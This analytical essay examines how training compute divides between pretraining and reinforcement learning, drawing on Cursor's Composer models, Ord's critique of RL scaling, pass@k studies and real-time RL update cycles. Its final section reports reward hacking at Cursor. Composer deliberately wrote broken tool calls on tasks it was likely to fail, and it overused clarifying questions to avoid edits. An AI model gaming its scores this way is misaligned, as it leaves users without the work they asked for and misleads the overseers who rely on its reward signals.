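Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and Cursor did the rest. A later article by Digital Applied (2026) describes this as a split of compute, which makes more sense because "the rest" included fine-tuning.

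Synopticon Research, an anonymous site, quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger describing a "4× scale-up". If Sanger meant that total compute was four times the base model's, Cursor's share was 75 per cent. If he meant that Cursor added four times the base model's compute, its share was 80 per cent. Robinson's statement that the base supplied a quarter of the total supports the first reading.

For Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's share of training compute at 85 per cent. The accompanying chart divides the total into Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's own training and RL, so Moonshot's work on both Kimi models makes up the other 15 per cent. The chart does not separate any RL that Moonshot did from its pretraining.

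The caption labels the 85 per cent "additional training and RL", so the figure covers more than RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the additional training for the previous model, Composer 2. Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, using texts of up to 32,000 tokens for most of this stage and up to 256,000 tokens for a shorter phase afterwards. It then did a brief round of supervised fine-tuning, followed by RL. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same recipe for Composer 2.5.

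In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano called the continued pretraining "almost sort of pre-training scale". If it took as much compute as the Kimi base, RL and the brief fine-tuning made up about 50 per cent of Composer 2's total compute and, on the same assumption, about 70 per cent of Composer 2.5's. If continued pretraining took half of Cursor's compute for Composer 2.5, their share would be 42 per cent. RL was probably a large part of Cursor's 85 per cent, but the published figures do not show that it was more than half.

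They do make it possible to estimate the amount of compute. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active weights, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per weight per token gives

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

Kimi K2.5 needed more training on top of this. If Cursor's chart measures FLOP and all of Moonshot's work was 15 per cent of the total, Cursor's 85 per cent was at least 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. At V3's cost per FLOP, that would cost at least $27 million.

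Cursor devotes a high share of its training compute to RL partly because of its business strategy. Cassano said that learning to pretrain a model first would have taken a long time, so the company worked "top down", starting with RL on other people's models. It also wanted a model only for software engineering inside its own product. A company that needs a general-purpose model and has to pay for its own base model may divide its compute differently.

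### One run, three shares

A hypothetical example shows how much RL's share of training depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a model and 1 × 10^24 FLOP for RL. It rents H100s at $2 per hour and achieves 35 per cent utilisation in pretraining and 10 per cent in RL. It also buys 300 imitation websites where the model can practise using a browser during RL. Kourabi and Patel give a typical price of $20,000 per site, so the websites cost $6 million.

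| Measure | Pretraining | RL | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 10% |
| Chip time | 7.2 million GPU-hours | 2.8 million GPU-hours | 28% |
| Money | $14.4 million | $11.6 million | 45% |

All three shares are correct for the same run. The FLOP share is the most useful for comparing computation, and the GPU-hour share shows how much of a cluster RL occupies. The dollar share is the hardest to compare between companies, because it depends on which costs the developer includes. This example leaves out the cost of pretraining data.

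The gap between the first two shares depends on how efficiently the developer runs RL. A forward pass is a third of the work of training, so Cassano argues that, with fully optimised software, generating rollouts should need only a third as many chips as training on them. This contradicts the common belief that generation has to use more compute. The Olmo 3 team used two and a half times as many chips for generation as for training. If a developer matched Cassano's ratio, RL would use chips about as efficiently as pretraining does, and its share of GPU-hours in the example would fall from 28 to 10 per cent.

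The dollar share can also fall because RL does not need all its chips in one place. For Composer 2, Cursor trained on one cluster but generated rollouts on several others around the world. It also used chips that normally ran Composer 1.5 for customers when demand was low. An accountant could charge those hours to RL at the full rental price, or treat them as nearly free because Cursor was already paying for the chips.

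A further choice is whether to count one model or several. If the developer in the example makes three models from the same base and does the same amount of RL on each, the RL share of each model is 10 per cent of the FLOP. For the three together it is 25 per cent, because the base model counts only once:

3 ÷ (9 + 3) = 25%.

If a developer only does RL on an old base model in a given year, RL accounts for 100 per cent of the compute in that year's final runs. Denain and Wu count a base model once when a company releases both the base and a fine-tuned version. A reader who adds up published totals for individual models can easily count it twice.

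The choice could matter a lot for OpenAI. According to Kourabi and Patel, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the GPT-4o base model, and OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from post-training alone. If so, most of the new training compute for those models went to post-training, even if each model's RL used less compute than GPT-4o's pretraining.

It matters just as much for Cursor whose spending is counted. Moonshot paid for the 15 per cent that came from Kimi. Apart from licence fees, all of Cursor's own spending on the final runs for Composer 2.5 went to later training. Because anyone can download Kimi K2.5, many other companies can build on the same pretraining.

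### When reinforcement learning is no longer a small expense

While RL was a tiny part of training, developers could multiply it with little effect on total compute. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9 per cent. Ord points out that once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. After that, each further tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total almost tenfold.

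A run can become very expensive even though each update to the weights is a small part of it. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates took an average of about ten GPU-hours each, or roughly $20. If xAI had made 10,000 updates (an invented number) in a $245 million RL stage for Grok 4, each would have cost about $24,500 and taken less than four minutes on 200,000 chips. According to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran much of the infrastructure, a training step for Cursor's Composer 2 took between five and fifteen minutes and produced a complete new set of weights. The speed of updates is therefore a misleading guide to the cost of a whole run, and vice versa.

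The growth of RL partly supports the second claim of the training-time premise, that materially better weights require a run on the scale of pretraining. R1's low cost was evidence against that claim. But if the next comparable improvement takes as much compute as pretraining, as Grok 4's might have, that evidence applies only to the early, easy gains. The third claim, that such a run takes months, still doesn't follow from the amount of compute alone. At an estimated 26 days, Grok 4's run would have been shorter than V3's pretraining, despite using 46 times as many GPU-hours.

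RL has also not replaced large pretraining runs. Kourabi and Patel credit Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from more pretraining, and report that OpenAI had fixed problems that held back its own pretraining. Even Cursor, which had done so much with another company's base model, announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* a much larger model trained from scratch with Musk's company, using ten times as much total compute.

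Grok 4.5, which the two companies released in July 2026, may be that model, although Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* does not identify it as such. A post by Cursor on its forum describes a new pretrained model that was then trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, followed by RL. Neither announcement gives the split of compute between these stages. Grok 4.6 followed a month later. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), its developers trained the previous model for longer and then did more fine-tuning and RL. The cost of the new base is therefore already spread over at least two models.

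A larger pretraining run can reduce RL's share even if the amount of RL stays the same or grows. If the new model uses ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5, all the compute Cursor added to Composer 2.5 would equal only 8.5 per cent of the new total. RL would have to use almost six times that amount to make up half of the new total.

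## How much capability can reinforcement learning add to an existing base model?

If RL could keep improving one base model indefinitely, developers could make better models without new pretraining, and the second claim of the training-time premise would be false. Some companies use a large share of their compute for RL, but that shows only what they are willing to pay for, not whether the gains will continue. Whether RL can replace pretraining depends on how soon its gains level off and what kind of gains they are.

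### A curve with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured how scores rise with RL compute when the base model and training problems stay the same. The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips and recommends a training recipe called ScaleRL. Most of the experiments trained an 8-billion-weight model on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection.

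Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the scores followed an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ ÷ *C*)^*B*)

- *C* is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours.
- *R* is the share of attempts at the test problems that succeed at that point.
- *R*₀ is the share that succeed before RL.
- *A* is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL compute.
- *C*ₘ (*C*_mid in the paper) is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
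- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent and has a ceiling of 60 per cent, with *C*ₘ = 2,000 GPU-hours and *B* = 1. It reaches 45 per cent after 2,000 GPU-hours and 57.3 per cent after 20,000. Another tenfold increase, to 200,000, adds only 2.4 percentage points.

A developer can fit this curve early in a run and use it to predict later scores. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the scores stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Their run used a lot of RL for a small model, since R1-Zero's RL took about as many GPU-hours, on slower chips, for a model with over 80 times as many weights.

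They also tested which choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model approach it sooner:

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A newer loss function (the formula that turns scores into weight changes), such as MiniMax's | Higher ceiling |
| More precise numbers in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 52 to 61 per cent |
| Longer rollouts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Slower start, higher ceiling |
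| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Sending new weights to the generators while rollouts are in progress | Same gains with less compute |
| Different ways of averaging and rescaling the scores | Mostly efficiency |

The first two effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Using more precise numbers, for example, made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model under the full recipe. A run that levels off may therefore have reached a limit of the training method, and a better method could improve the same base model further.

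Model size had a more lasting effect. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion weights per token, overtook the smaller model using a sixth as much RL compute. If the fitted ceilings are right, no amount of extra RL with the same recipe and problems would bring the smaller model up to Scout's level.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also found that the base model matters. They used RL on maths problems to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but this advantage grew little beyond 32 billion weights. The largest Qwen model scored about 59 per cent on the test problems, while a Llama model of nearly the same size peaked at about 50 per cent after the same kind of training.

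The gains were also narrow. Training on maths barely improved coding or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Pretraining improves a model at many things at once, so replacing it with RL would require practice tasks in every area that matters. New tasks could also raise the performance ceiling, since ScaleRL's formula assumes a fixed set of problems.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

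Toby Ord objects to relying on RL mainly because of its cost. He makes two arguments, one about information and one based on OpenAI's published charts.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord argues that RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of new information, while a right-or-wrong score in RL provides at most one bit for a whole rollout. That is 30,000 times less information per token for a 10,000-token rollout, and 3 million times less for a long software task that takes a million tokens. Ord therefore expects the gains from RL to be narrower, with fewer improvements in areas that nobody trained the model on. Tan and colleagues' results fit this prediction.

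Ord admits that the argument could be much weaker than it seems. These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and much of the information in pretraining text, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is of little use.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, develops the second point. An RL score contains little information, but all of it concerns success at the task the developer cares about. The post notes that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though it provides information at every token. But the post also supports Ord's view that RL can change a model only slightly and needs a strong base. RL could not teach a model English from nothing. For harder tasks, developers first use mid-training until some of the model's attempts succeed.

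The second argument compares RL with inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question, mostly by writing a longer chain of reasoning. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on AIME from about 20 to 80 per cent. Ord points out that 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases, four instead of two:

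10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 times more RL compute.

The chart for o3 supports this, with a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

Ord also made a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching the gain from one GPT generation would take a million times more RL compute.

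RL was a bargain only while it was a small part of training. Suppose that it has caught up with pretraining and each uses one unit of compute. The total is then 2, and a tenfold increase in RL raises it to 1 + 10 = 11:

11 ÷ 2 = 5.5.

The developer now needs 5.5 times as much training compute for a gain that Ord estimates users could also get by letting the model write about three times as many tokens. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from the same point would multiply total training compute by 101 ÷ 2 = 50.5.

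Ord argues that most of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use long chains of reasoning well, which users pay for every time they ask a question. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6. When their answers were the same length, the newer model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens.

### Epoch AI's reply and the results since

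Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to do better on tasks that a model can already solve. It also agrees that much of RL's benefit depends on longer outputs. But it warns against relying on the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts with missing numbers. (Ord's paper does cite a version of the o1 chart with relative amounts of compute.)

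Epoch AI also objects that better methods can make the line steeper. In the ScaleRL experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, a common RL method, although these runs used far less compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's line became twice as steep, RL would need 100 times more compute for the same gain, rather than 10,000 times more. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

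Information efficiency alone does not explain the slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same amount, its line on a logarithmic chart would shift to the right but stay just as steep. The line flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. Rollouts that grow longer during training could have this effect, but developers can partly control their length.

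Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price users pay for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5–10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27 per cent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may make this fall in price look faster than it is.

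In November 2025, Ord predicted that 10 or 100 times more RL might bring "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which further gains from RL would no longer be cheap. He also thought growth in pretraining had stalled and AI companies might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

Progress since then has been much faster than this suggests. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, OpenAI reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI credits its combined work on pretraining, RL and alignment. Pretraining has not stalled either. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cites OpenAI's measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict unseen code.

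Ord's broader pessimism was therefore wrong, but his narrower claim about RL is still untested. OpenAI has not said how much RL it used to train GPT-6 Astra. Pretraining also improved, so the model's scores do not show what RL could have added to an old base model.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary score with one attempt. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

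1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent, but its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, is 99.4 per cent. After RL, the model solves eight of the problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other two. It is far more useful on a single attempt, with a pass@1 of 72 per cent, but its pass@100 has fallen to 80 per cent because it can no longer solve two of the problems.

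In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. This held for maths, coding and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

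Lucky guesses could explain such a result in maths, where wrong reasoning can lead to the right answer. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are much less likely in coding, where a program has to pass every test.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (Yue et al., 2025) concluded that current RL methods bring out reasoning the base model already has, while distillation from a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns. The paper left open whether RL could also add them with more compute or with tasks that take the model many turns.

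Later studies of small and medium-sized models mostly agree:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got right only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.
- Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL-trained models with the reasoning models they came from. Problems that the original model could not solve in eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 points to the gain on any of four test sets.

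Yang also found that, with limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, most of the change in scores after RL came from how often the model reached an answer before the limit. Given more tokens, the original models closed most of the gap with the RL-trained models. When the original model had enough tokens to finish, RL mostly made its answers more reliable.

The best evidence that RL can add new capability comes from agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained with RL to search for information. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out a crossover like the one Yue and colleagues found, but the trained model had a large lead.

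Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* provides similar evidence from software engineering. The model's average score and its best-of-*K* score, the best result from *K* attempts at the same task, both rose throughout RL. If RL had only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the average should have risen while the best-of-*K* score stayed flat or fell. Cursor concluded that RL had also increased the range of correct solutions the model could find. This is stronger evidence about current practice than most of the maths studies, because Composer 2 is a much larger model trained on long, realistic tasks. But it is one company's account of its own model, and a higher best-of-*K* score does not prove that the base model could never have found the same solutions.

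The effect of RL may also depend on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to an unfinished base model and found that pass@1 and pass@32 both improved. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL only made the model more consistent. This does not fully explain the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their maths tests. But they used many more attempts, and the crossover may appear only with that many.

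Pass@*k* is an imperfect test of what a base model can do, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating it as an exact measure. With enough attempts, even a program that picks tokens at random would write a correct proof without being able to do maths. A solution that the base model finds once in a thousand attempts is useful only if somebody can run that many attempts and recognise the correct one.

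### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

It is hard to study how pretraining affects RL in large language models because few researchers can afford to repeat both stages many times. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the moves in human games, then fine-tuned them on examples that explore possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, the models attempted chess puzzles and received a reward only if every move was correct.

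The team tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between them. With a small budget, nearly all of the compute should go to pretraining, because RL could not make up for weak pretraining. RL's best share grew with the budget, rising from 5 to 32 per cent of compute for the model with 20 million weights.

These are shares of the arithmetic. RL uses chips less efficiently, so on Denain and Wu's assumptions 32 per cent of the arithmetic would take about 52–77 per cent of the chip time. The best division could therefore be quite different for a developer who pays for chips by the hour.

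Shen and colleagues summarised the relationship between the two stages as

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*ref).

Here *R* is pass@1 after RL, *L* is the pretraining loss (the model's error in predicting moves in new games), *N* is the number of weights, *T* is the number of pretraining tokens and *C* is the RL compute. The function *f* gives the score at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, *C*ref, and *g* gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster as RL compute increased.

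The formula has no ceiling because most of the runs ended before the scores levelled off. It describes the middle of an S-shaped curve like ScaleRL's, so extending it to very large amounts of RL would overestimate the gains.

RL quickly improved the 20-million-weight model's pass@16 score at first, but the scores of larger models stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and extra pretraining was often a better use of the compute. These results agree with those of Yue and colleagues. With chess, the team could also investigate the reasons for these scores by calculating the probability a model gave to every legal move.

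On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent to one of the model's three most likely moves. But it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely, which helps to explain why pass@16 rose so little. RL can therefore produce solutions that the model almost never reached before, while making other problems harder to solve. Whether a rise from very unlikely to likely counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

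To see whether the pattern extends beyond chess, the team pretrained a 1-billion-weight language model mainly on mathematical text, then applied the same fine-tuning and RL to versions pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Again, versions with more pretraining improved faster during RL and reached higher scores. The team tested only one small language model and did not use it to find the best division of compute.

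Cursor found a similar link in a model closer to commercial size. It gave versions of a 30-billion-weight Qwen coding model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same fine-tuning and RL. The versions that predicted Cursor's code better also earned higher RL rewards. Composer 2 is therefore evidence for both sides, because its RL seems to have done more than make existing solutions reliable, but RL worked better after more continued pretraining.

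The size of Composer 2's gain over its base model, Kimi K2.5, is uncertain. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi scored 36.0, and Composer 2 scored 61.3 after continued pretraining and RL. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, Kimi scored 65.1 in Cursor's harness and Composer 2 scored 73.7. But Moonshot, Kimi's developer, reported a score of 73.0 for it on that test, so much of the gain there may come from learning to work in Cursor's harness.

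### What reliability is worth

Even if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, it can greatly improve performance on long tasks. A comment in *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a LessWrong discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper, gives the example of a task that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A base model that gets each step right half the time can technically do the task, but it succeeds only about once in a million attempts, which is too rarely to be useful. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 99 per cent, the model completes the task 82 per cent of the time.

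This matters for the training-time premise because AI research consists largely of long tasks. A model that can write an experiment, run it, find the errors and repeat without losing track is significantly better at improving AI, even if it could already do each step occasionally. RL can therefore produce significant improvements without new pretraining, which counts against the second claim.

Another commenter replied that such gains are still limited. If RL only makes the base model more reliable at what it can sometimes do, it can't complete a task that includes a step it never gets right, however reliable the other steps become. In AI research, that step might be thinking of a better training method.

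It is unclear how soon a developer would reach that ceiling. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI kept building on GPT-4o, one base model supported 18 months of major improvements. OpenAI then returned to larger pretraining runs, but RL on GPT-4o may still have been working when a stronger base became the better investment. We would expect this from the chess results for a developer that had already done a lot of RL on an old base.

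## How quickly can a model in use be given new weights?

During training, a model's weights can change every few minutes. A developer that keeps training a released model can deploy new weights every few hours. Users usually wait weeks or months, though, for a clearly more capable model. People sometimes give any of these three intervals as the time an AI needs to update itself, so the training-time premise can seem obviously right or obviously wrong depending on which they mean.

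### From a user's reaction to new weights

Cursor updates its models unusually often. It trains Composer partly on the reactions of real users, which it calls real-time RL, and does the same with Tab, a small model that suggests the programmer's next change. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported that the company could release an improved version of Composer as often as every five hours. Each cycle has six steps:

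1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens.
2. Cursor's software turns those responses into scores.
3. The training program calculates how to change all the weights.
4. Automatic tests, including CursorBench, check that the new version has not become significantly worse.
5. Cursor sends the new weights to the servers that run the model.
6. The servers switch to the new weights, and the next cycle begins.

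Cursor keeps most details of Composer's scores secret, but it has explained the idea behind Tab's. In a simplified version from Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing earns 0. If the user has a probability *p* of accepting, the average score for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

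Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if the user is more than 25 per cent likely to accept it. After this training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and users accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them. This means users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to ignore.

Cursor has not said how Composer's five hours divide among the steps, but the arithmetic of training probably takes a small part of them. If one cycle trained Composer 2, which uses 32 billion weights per token, on 2 billion tokens, it would need

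6 × (32 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) ≈ 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

At the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved in pretraining V3, this computation would take about 310 GPU-hours, or less than 20 minutes on 1,000 chips, and cost about $620 at $2 per GPU-hour. Cursor doesn't have to pay for extra rollouts, because the model has already written the text for Cursor's users.

Much of the time is probably spent waiting for users, who usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Even for Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. Cursor wants all the data to come from the current version, so the training chips have to wait until enough users have tried the new weights. Federico Cassano said in the Sequoia Capital interview that the chips stand idle for long periods.

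Cursor also needs a lot of data for each update because scores from real users are noisy. Ordinary RL can compare many attempts at the same task, but a real user sees only one, so a bad score may reflect a hard task or an impatient user. Averaging over billions of tokens removes much of this noise. In five hours, ordinary RL on Composer 2 would update the weights 20–60 times, at 5–15 minutes per step, while a real-time cycle seems to make only one or a few large updates.

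Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and the delay before responses fell by 10.3 per cent. These figures measure the whole improvement that Cursor tested, which may have taken many five-hour cycles, rather than the gain from each one.

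### Sending a trillion weights

The training chips have to send new weights to the chips that run the model. Several developers have timed this with Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares four methods. The package description for Moonshot's own tool, *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), gives a time for thousands of GPUs. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 384 GPUs.

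| Method | Time to update Kimi K2 |
|---|---|
| Save the weights to disk and reload them | several minutes |
| Broadcast the whole model to every chip | 53 seconds |
| Moonshot's checkpoint-engine | about 20 seconds |
| Send each chip its own part (Hao and colleagues) | 7.5 seconds |
| Send each chip its own part (LMSYS) | 7.2 seconds |
| Perplexity's method, as listed by LMSYS | about 1.2 seconds |

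The setups differ, so the table is only a rough ranking. Hao and colleagues, for example, sent 16-bit weights, which take up twice as much space as the 8-bit weights in LMSYS's test. *Read on Kimi-K2*, jianyuh's (2025) notes on Moonshot's technical report, puts a full update at under 30 seconds, which is consistent with Moonshot's figure.

A broadcast is slow because each chip receives the whole model but runs only part of it. If eight chips share a matrix, each keeps an eighth and discards the rest. Sending each chip only its own part would avoid this waste, but the right part depends on how the software divides, joins and rearranges each model's matrices. Hao and colleagues solved this with a dry run, in which the software simulates loading the model without the actual weights and records which pieces each chip keeps. Every later transfer follows that record. On a 235-billion-weight Qwen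 model, this and other changes, such as preparing one layer while sending another, cut the time from 65 seconds to 3.5.

These methods rely on very fast connections within one data centre, but Cursor had spread Composer 2's rollouts over distant clusters, so it sent only the changes in the weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, after each training step every training chip compares its new weights with the ones it last uploaded, compresses the difference and sends it to shared cloud storage. Each cluster then downloads the differences and reconstructs the full model exactly.

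The differences are small because a single RL step changes the weights very little. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so a tiny change often leaves the stored number the same. The report puts the compressed difference at a handful of gigabytes for the whole model. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said in the Sequoia Capital interview that it might be 20 times smaller than the full model. That would be about 50 gigabytes. The two figures may describe different stages of training. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, sending the full terabyte takes more than 13 minutes, while 50 gigabytes takes 40 seconds and 5 gigabytes takes 4 seconds.

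Dzhulgakov said that a transfer usually took less than a minute, after which the servers paused for about 30 seconds to swap the weights. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup similar to Cursor's at Cognition, another developer of coding agents. Cognition trained a model on clusters across three continents and sent weight updates through cloud storage.

Cursor uses the same system to send real-time updates to the servers its customers use. At these speeds, the transfer and swap take about half a per cent of the five-hour cycle. Even reloading the model from disk would add only minutes. Fast transfer matters much more within a training run, where a delay of several minutes after every step could nearly double its length.

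### Changing weights in the middle of a rollout

A server can load new weights partway through a rollout. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the training program sends new weights to the servers after every update. The servers pause briefly to load them, then continue each unfinished rollout from the next token, leaving the earlier tokens unchanged.

Suppose a rollout takes ten minutes to generate and the training program updates the weights every two minutes. By the time the rollout is finished, its first tokens come from weights that are five updates old, while its last tokens come from almost current ones. If the servers had kept the old weights until the end, every token would have come from weights five updates old. Changing weights midway therefore keeps the training data fresher without leaving chips idle. But if the developer adds chips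 to make updates twice as fast, the first tokens will come from weights ten updates old, so this method cannot speed up training indefinitely.

Piché and colleagues used it to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 17,000 maths problems, using 128 H100s. The model reached the same scores about twice as fast as with conventional RL, which alternates between generating a large set of rollouts and training on them. They had the conventional method generate enough rollouts for 32 updates at a time, because training became unstable with 64. They estimated the conventional method's speed from tests on fewer chips, so the factor of two is approximate, but it agrees with what Senghaas and colleagues found for INTELLECT-3.

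Composer 2's developers also changed its weights during rollouts. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report for another model, describes a cautious version of this approach. That model's developers discard any rollout more than one update old. They keep the model's internal record of earlier tokens, even though the old weights computed it, because recalculating it after every update would take time.

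### When the scores reward the wrong thing

A shorter cycle also gives people less time to notice that the model is learning something unwanted from the scores. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases at Cursor.

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and sometimes it writes a tool call that doesn't work. At first, Cursor left these examples out of training, and Composer learned to write broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 20 per cent chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Broken calls had no score, so training didn't discourage them. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

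The other case was harder to spot because a good assistant does ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's score depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. The scoring did not limit how often it asked, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the scoring.

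Jackson and colleagues argue that such problems are more likely in real-time RL but also easier to discover. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work isn't done, and their complaints reveal the exploit. This is a good argument for problems that annoy users, but it is much weaker for problems they enjoy.

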